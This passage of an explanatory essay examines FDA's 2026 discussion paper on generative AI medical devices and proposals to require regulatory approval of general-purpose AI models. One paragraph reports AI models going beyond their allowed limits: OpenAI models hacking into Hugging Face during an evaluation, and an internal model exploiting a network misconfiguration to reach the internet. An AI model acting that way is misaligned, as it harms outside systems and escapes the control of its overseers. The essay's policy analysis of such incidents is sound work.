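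A maker could check the assumption by choosing some indications at random and testing each one thoroughly. If the device handles five of the 100 indications badly, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about a third of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the maker would have to test 45. At 299 cases each, that comes to 13,455 cases, less than half of the 29,900 needed to test all 100 indications but still far more than 2,990. Finding one weak indication would show that the skill scores can't be trusted, but it wouldn't identify the other four, so the maker would then have to look for them or narrow the product.

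So a competency test is most defensible where an error in an untested indication would be mild or where somebody would catch it. FDA's grid is roughly meant to identify these cases. A high pooled score might be enough for a tool that explains common rashes to doctors. But the maker of a device that tells patients whether to go to hospital should test each dangerous condition separately, because there are few enough to do so.

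Lenz's more basic objection is that FDA doesn't explain how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary and whose behaviour may keep changing. A maker normally derives a device's pass marks from those requirements. Lenz also sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, which every device maker already does, and isn't sure the new vocabulary will help.

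### Less proof before sale, more checking after

Since no premarket test can cover everything, FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for more monitoring once people use it. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

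Innolitics regards this trade as the most important idea in the paper. Its author proposed it at the advisory committee's public hearing in November 2024, arguing that FDA could accept a lighter premarket package if makers checked their devices' performance every night.

Innolitics argues that a premarket study measures one version in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring after launch catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies through FDA review, but its argument doesn't depend on that. The sampling problem above supports the argument, because real use provides a fair sample of what people ask, which test designers lack.

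The drawback is that patients encounter errors before reviewers find them. Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day, clinicians review 100 of them, and 1 in 1,000 contains a serious error. The reviewers would need about 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, and by then the chatbot would have made about 300. Reviewers also see only the conversation, and often can't tell from the text that a patient's headache was caused by bleeding in the brain.

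FDA has offered a version of this trade before. In guidance on weighing benefits and risks, the agency wrote that collecting data after a device goes on sale may allow it to authorize the device while questions about effectiveness remain. In Lenz's experience, it has been reluctant to do so. One reason may be that withdrawing a product that clinics depend on is much harder than refusing to authorize it. If FDA agrees to the trade, it will need to say beforehand which monitoring results would lead it to take the device off the market. TEMPO's rules don't specify this.

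Device companies may also want the lighter tests before sale but not the heavier duties that come with them afterward. When FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in real use, it received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports a similar position from AdvaMed, the main device trade association. Hospitals don't want to do the work either. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association asks the agency to keep the burden on users low.

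### Why a model developer would file

FDA's other institutional idea is a Foundation Model Device Master File, to which a model developer could submit confidential information. Device makers would need the developer's permission to refer to the file and wouldn't see its contents. FDA already runs a master file programme for components and materials. A model's file might include its architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, benchmark results for different groups of patients, and commitments to announce updates. Filing would not authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

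The file would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could set a developer apart from its competitors, because device makers would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. A single file also spares the developer from negotiating a confidentiality agreement with every small company that asks. Developers that sell in the EU already have to document much of this under Article 53 of the AI Act, so the extra work might be modest.

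The reasons not to file look stronger, at least for the largest developers. Medical device makers probably account for a tiny share of their sales, and a promise to give notice of updates would restrict how they run their main business. A file on how the model fails in health care might also be used against them, in a lawsuit by an injured patient or to argue that they intend the model for medical use. FDA could partly ease that last worry by stating that it won't treat a master file as evidence of intended use. It could also make filing more useful to developers, for example by asking device makers for less testing when the model has a good file. That would need care, since the whole approach depends on testing the finished device.

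### Licensing AI like a doctor

Some of the work FDA draws on goes further by proposing to license AI systems. Innolitics lists three articles the agency cites: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Lenz describes the medical model behind FDA's approach as a sequence of training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues have proposed a similar pathway in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, according to Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026).

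FDA authorizes a device for stated uses, whereas a state licence lets a doctor treat any condition within their competence. Licensing would suit a general-purpose model far better than device law does, because a licensed chatbot could answer questions about gout and asthma without a separate indication for each. FDA's proposal is more cautious, because it adopts only the way doctors are tested and would still authorize each device for an intended use.

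The analogy with doctors is weakest on scale. An exam that occasionally passes a poor candidate is tolerable for doctors because each one sees a limited number of patients, but a single version of a model may advise millions and make the same mistake with all of them. Responsibility also differs. Doctors know they can lose their licence and livelihood, while suspending a model's licence would punish its developer only if the developer earns enough from medicine to care.

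Some legal experts also doubt FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and expect confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, and Utah is already treating one company's AI somewhat as it would treat a prescriber. If FDA certified a device's general competence, a state medical board could reasonably ask whether the agency had begun to regulate medical practice.

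The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability that no test has shown. It would rather have makers show that their devices can do specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognizing when to escalate, and state where the devices are unreliable. Many of FDA's ten elements are already tasks of that kind, so the disagreement is partly about wording. It becomes substantive when a maker wants to use good scores on a sample of tasks to claim competence in the rest of medicine.

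### What the comments asked for

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that make these devices to answer for their safety and performance, because they consider the makers best placed to evaluate them. This position fits what physicians told the American Medical Association when they ranked clear liability rules first, but it conflicts with FDA's suggestion that clinicians and institutions might share the monitoring. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects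 patients while supporting responsible innovation, a position broad enough for nearly everyone in this debate to accept.

The Chamber, which drew on feedback from device makers and foundation model providers, asked FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that collects points for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends changing a drug immediately. The distinction is fair, but it supports considering whether a clinician reviews the output before the patient acts on it, and for many patient-facing products no clinician does.

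Device makers and medical specialists had already disagreed about whether the law needs changing. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the 2024 committee meeting, AdvaMed told FDA its existing powers before and after sale were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency had to adapt its pathways. Patient organizations have put more weight on consistent performance and public trust. The National Health Council, whose members include the leading American patient groups, made both a priority in comments on AI that it sent to FDA before the discussion paper.

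A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the paper is meant to inform future guidance. In early November, two weeks after the comment period closed, Reuter described FDA as still planning to develop a policy on generative AI devices.

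## Proposals to govern general-purpose AI the way medical products are governed

FDA's 2026 proposal would still authorize each medical device for a stated use. A more ambitious idea, often called an "FDA for AI", would require a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before its developer releases it, whatever people will use it for. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, backed the idea in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* supports it by arguing that AI companies have already broken their voluntary safety commitments.

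### Three versions of the idea

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) models its proposal on FDA's treatment of Class III devices. The institute, a British research organization, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as those devices and that their risks may be as severe. It recommends requiring developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before selling it, with outside audits as part of the evidence. Each application in a high-risk field would need a second approval. The maker of a diagnostic assistant, for example, would still need its own authorization, but a regulator would already have examined the underlying model.

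The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more doubtful about approving models. In a list of key insights, AI Now Institute (2024) wrote that the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications. It thought that identifying all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance might be intractable, and that financial regulation, which deals with systemic risk, might be a better guide. The full report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024), is mainly about drugs. Remmelt (2024), in a post of the same name, quotes its argument that the FDA's rules produce information as well as safer products, because companies have to run studies they would otherwise skip and the whole field learns from the results.

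In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the limits of the comparison. They define approval regulation as a system in which a government licence depends on required experiments. They find that it fits advanced AI poorly in four ways: the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can estimate the probabilities of some harms, harm can spread to people who never chose to use the product, and many companies and users shape what a model does. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval outright, but they think regulators could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, argues that governments should seriously consider approval but take preparatory steps first.

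### What governments have proposed and adopted

China already has something close to an approval requirement, though it covers services rather than models. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024. The assessments deal largely with the content a service may produce, including political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for models and high-risk uses, but developers don't need approval to release a model.

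In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they regulate how a company behaves, not whether it may release a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

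In practice the government has gone further. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The center believes OpenAI had taken note of the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic. This is a kind of approval without a statute. The FDA has to give a company reasons for refusing a device, and the company can appeal. The White House, by contrast, had not published its framework for testing models weeks after finalizing it in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

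On 29 September the administration, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX announced an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord isn't binding. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

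Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them alongside the measures already in place.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it attaches to | Does a release need approval? |
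|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI | In force | A service offered to the public | Yes, in effect |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | The company | No |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Each model, before release | No |
| September accord | Voluntary | The company | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Mainly the company, through audits and reports | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
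| MONITOR Act | Bill | Each advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Each model, before internal use as well as release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

Other bills take different approaches. One from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call (2026), *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

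None of the American measures in the table depends on what the developer says its model is for. This is their main difference from device law, where regulation depends almost entirely on the stated use.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A trial of a blood pressure drug starts with an indication, such as high blood pressure in adults. It has an endpoint, such as the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks, and a comparator, such as a placebo. These choices make it easy to work out the size of the trial. If researchers expect the drug to lower pressure by 5 mmHg more than the placebo, and the standard deviation of individual results is 15 mmHg, they need about 140 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

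A general-purpose model has no indication, but a regulator could test it against a list of dangers instead. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that a standards body test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). Such a list gives testers something definite to look for, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought to include, which is AI Now's objection to approving models.

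Choosing an endpoint is harder. Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers make a biological weapon, so testers have to measure something related, such as how many novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help. That measure might overstate or understate the real danger.

The choice of comparator can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete the procedure with a search engine, 18 percent with last year's model and 20 percent with the new one. The new model doubles the search engine's success rate but adds very little to the old model's. A drug regulator faces a similar choice between a placebo and an existing drug, but the existing drug has usually had to beat a placebo first, while last year's model may never have had to pass any test.

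A mistaken approval is harder to undo when the product can be copied. Pharmacies can take a drug off their shelves within days, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies before the regulator finds a problem, and any of them can train away the safeguards. Approving such a model is more like approving an implant, which can't be removed without surgery even if it is recalled.

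A model can also do harm before it is released. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident pushed lawmakers towards mandatory testing before deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. But the models did this in a test, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Lorica (2026) writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

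FDA's authority over drugs begins before sale. A company that wants to try a new drug in people must first apply and wait 30 days, during which FDA can stop the trial. Internal use of a powerful AI model resembles that stage, so the medical comparison fits here too. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, as would the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by the campaign group Future of Life Institute to require independent testing before internal use as well as before deployment.

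### Which parts of the medical system might transfer

Each part of medical regulation can be judged separately, and putting the burden of proof on the maker probably has the best record. Until 1962, US law required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress then added a requirement to prove effectiveness, and FDA reviewed the drugs it had already allowed onto the market. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Some had been on sale for decades, and their makers had had little reason to test whether they worked. In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, a chapter of its report, the AI Now Institute argues that AI policymakers make the same omission by concentrating on risk and rarely asking whether a system works.

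A maker can carry the burden of proof only if there is a specific claim to prove. "This model is safe" is too vague, but "this model helps a novice grow a named pathogen no more than a search engine does" could be tested. The regulator also needs the staff to check the proof and the power to refuse approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a framework for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, because CAISI could not block a release and developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests funding an AI regulator at least as well as regulators in other safety-critical fields, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has over 1,000 staff.

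Staged testing exposes a few people to a product before many, but it fails if the early stages can't reveal the harm. In 2005 FDA allowed the sale of Wingspan, a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain, under an exemption for rare conditions. The main evidence was a study of 45 patients. A later randomized trial stopped enrolling in 2011, after 451 patients. Within 30 days, 14.7 percent of the patients who got the stent had a stroke or died, compared with 5.8 percent of those who had only drugs and other medical treatment. The first study had no control group, so it could not have shown this difference.

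AI developers already release some models in stages, but the early users aren't representative of later ones. The trusted partners who tried GPT-5.6 first were unlikely to misuse it, so a limited preview is better at finding faults than at measuring misuse. A developer's own researchers and automated agents usually use a model before anyone else, often with more access than any customer will have, so some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model in its own research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the risks of connecting a model to a lab's research tools and training systems, and that seems right.

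Reporting of adverse events has a mixed record. Surgeons use power morcellators to cut up fibroids, usually benign growths in the womb, so they can remove the pieces through small incisions. If the patient has an undetected cancer, the tool can spread it. FDA began clearing morcellators in the 1990s but did not receive its first report of a cancer spread by one until December 2013, according to the US Government Accountability Office. In 2014 FDA estimated that about 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had an undetected sarcoma, the type of cancer that caused most concern. Makers and hospitals had a legal duty to report injuries, but to do so they first had to recognize that the device had contributed.

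An AI reporting system would have the same weakness. A company will probably notice if an AI model has broken into its systems, but a clinic may never learn that its patients came in late because a chatbot had reassured them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers also disclose near misses, and that companies and professionals who use a model report incidents too. Reports from these users would help most with harms that only they can see.

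Advance authorization of changes, as in FDA's change control plans, has a short record, but there is a clear example of what happens without it. In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to reach the bile ducts. The company had decided that the change didn't need a new 510(k), and FDA later disagreed. Nobody outside the company had looked at the new design before doctors used it. By early 2015, seven patients at a Los Angeles hospital had caught drug-resistant infections from contaminated scopes of this type, and two of them had died. The scopes were very hard to clean, though an earlier review might not have caught that problem.

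A developer knows when it will update its model, but nobody can list in advance what a new training run will teach the model. The alternative is to agree on limits instead of specific changes. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This depends on measuring that growth, and the Council on Foreign Relations observes that there is no settled science for doing so.

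A confidential file, like the master files FDA keeps on drug ingredients, helps regulators only if they know what to look for. Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company with such a file, supplied the ingredient for many tablets of valsartan, a blood pressure drug. In 2018 regulators learned that the ingredient contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen that had formed during manufacture. FDA thought NDMA might have been in the tablets for up to four years, and estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose daily for that long, one extra person might get cancer. FDA could read about the manufacturing process, but neither the agency nor the industry knew it could produce NDMA.

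Governing AI this way would first require access to the models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies now decide whether to give evaluators access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A confidential file on an AI model would therefore need much stronger protection than the formula for a blood pressure drug.

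### Cost, delay and capture

Hinton put the cost of getting a drug through FDA at about a billion dollars and said AI companies should face at least a similar requirement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). The largest developers could pay that, but a university or small company could not. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high costs may favour existing large companies, and suggests lighter rules for smaller firms with fewer users. An earlier draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

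Delay is a more serious problem than the fee. A 30-day review is short by medical standards, since the FDA spent 85 days on UpDoc's insulin calculator. But a developer that finished a major model every three months would be waiting a third of the time. The delay could also hurt cybersecurity defenders who need the model. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that defenders should get early access to powerful tools and that the government should support voluntary testing instead of requiring approval. A staged release could give defenders that access while the review continues. Even Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

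The same essay objects that an approval process for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint, meaning government censorship before publication, which the US Constitution rarely allows. This is a strong argument against a regulator that judges what a chatbot may say but a weaker one against a regulator that tests whether a model can break into computers by itself, though the courts haven't settled the question.

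Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is a risk because AI companies have most of the expertise. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Lawmakers need technical help from companies, but they don't have to adopt the companies' draft bills.

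Who pays the testers also matters. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations. Lorica and the Council on Foreign Relations compare such arrangements to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated.

A closer parallel comes from medicine, where device makers in Europe choose and pay their notified bodies. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's audits missed the fraud, which French inspectors uncovered in 2010, after around 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The MDR now requires notified bodies to make unannounced inspections.

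AI verifiers can be independent even if industry funds them. The FDA collects fees from the companies it reviews, but Congress sets the terms and companies can't choose a more lenient reviewer. AI verifiers could work similarly if a regulator assigned them and developers paid into a common fund. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further for the standards themselves, allowing only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe".

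### Equivalence and disclaimers

Of all the parts of device law, an AI regulator has most reason to avoid copying the 510(k) route. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub against each other, reached the US market through it without a clinical trial. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of predicates, the earlier devices its clearance relied on, and found 95 going back more than five decades. About 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

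The wider statistics are less clear than critics suggest. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen found that 80 of the 113 recalls FDA considered potentially life-threatening or very serious from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). But FDA clears thousands of devices a year that way and approves only a few dozen new ones through premarket approval, which accounted for 21 of the recalls. Premarket approval therefore had more serious recalls per device, as one would expect from a route meant for riskier products, so the figures can't show how much harm a stricter review would have prevented. The ASR hip is better evidence, because a trial of a few hundred patients would probably have exposed its high failure rate.

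An AI regulator could do the same by approving any model that is no more dangerous than those already on sale. Developers already have a reason to argue for this, since blocking one model does little good if a rival offers the same abilities. But if every model serves as the predicate for the next, small increases in danger can add up, as small losses of accuracy can over a series of device updates. The regulator could prevent this by always comparing new models with the same baseline, such as the search engine in the example with the novices. It would then sometimes have to refuse a model only slightly more dangerous than one already in use, or withdraw the older one too.

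Disclaimers are less of a problem for a general regime than for device law. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis, but a rule based on the company's revenue or the amount of computing used in training would still cover the model. However, better training methods can give a model below the computing threshold the same abilities as last year's model above it. Regulators would have to keep revising the thresholds, or test what models can do and accept the problems of measuring those abilities.

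A model-level rule also leaves most medical risks unaddressed. The bills and proposals concentrate on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A model could pass tests for all of these and still tell someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor in two days. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed second approval, for applications in high-risk fields, is meant to address such risks. But if that approval depends on the developer's stated purpose, as in device law, the developer of a general chatbot could still avoid it by stating that the chatbot is not for medical use.
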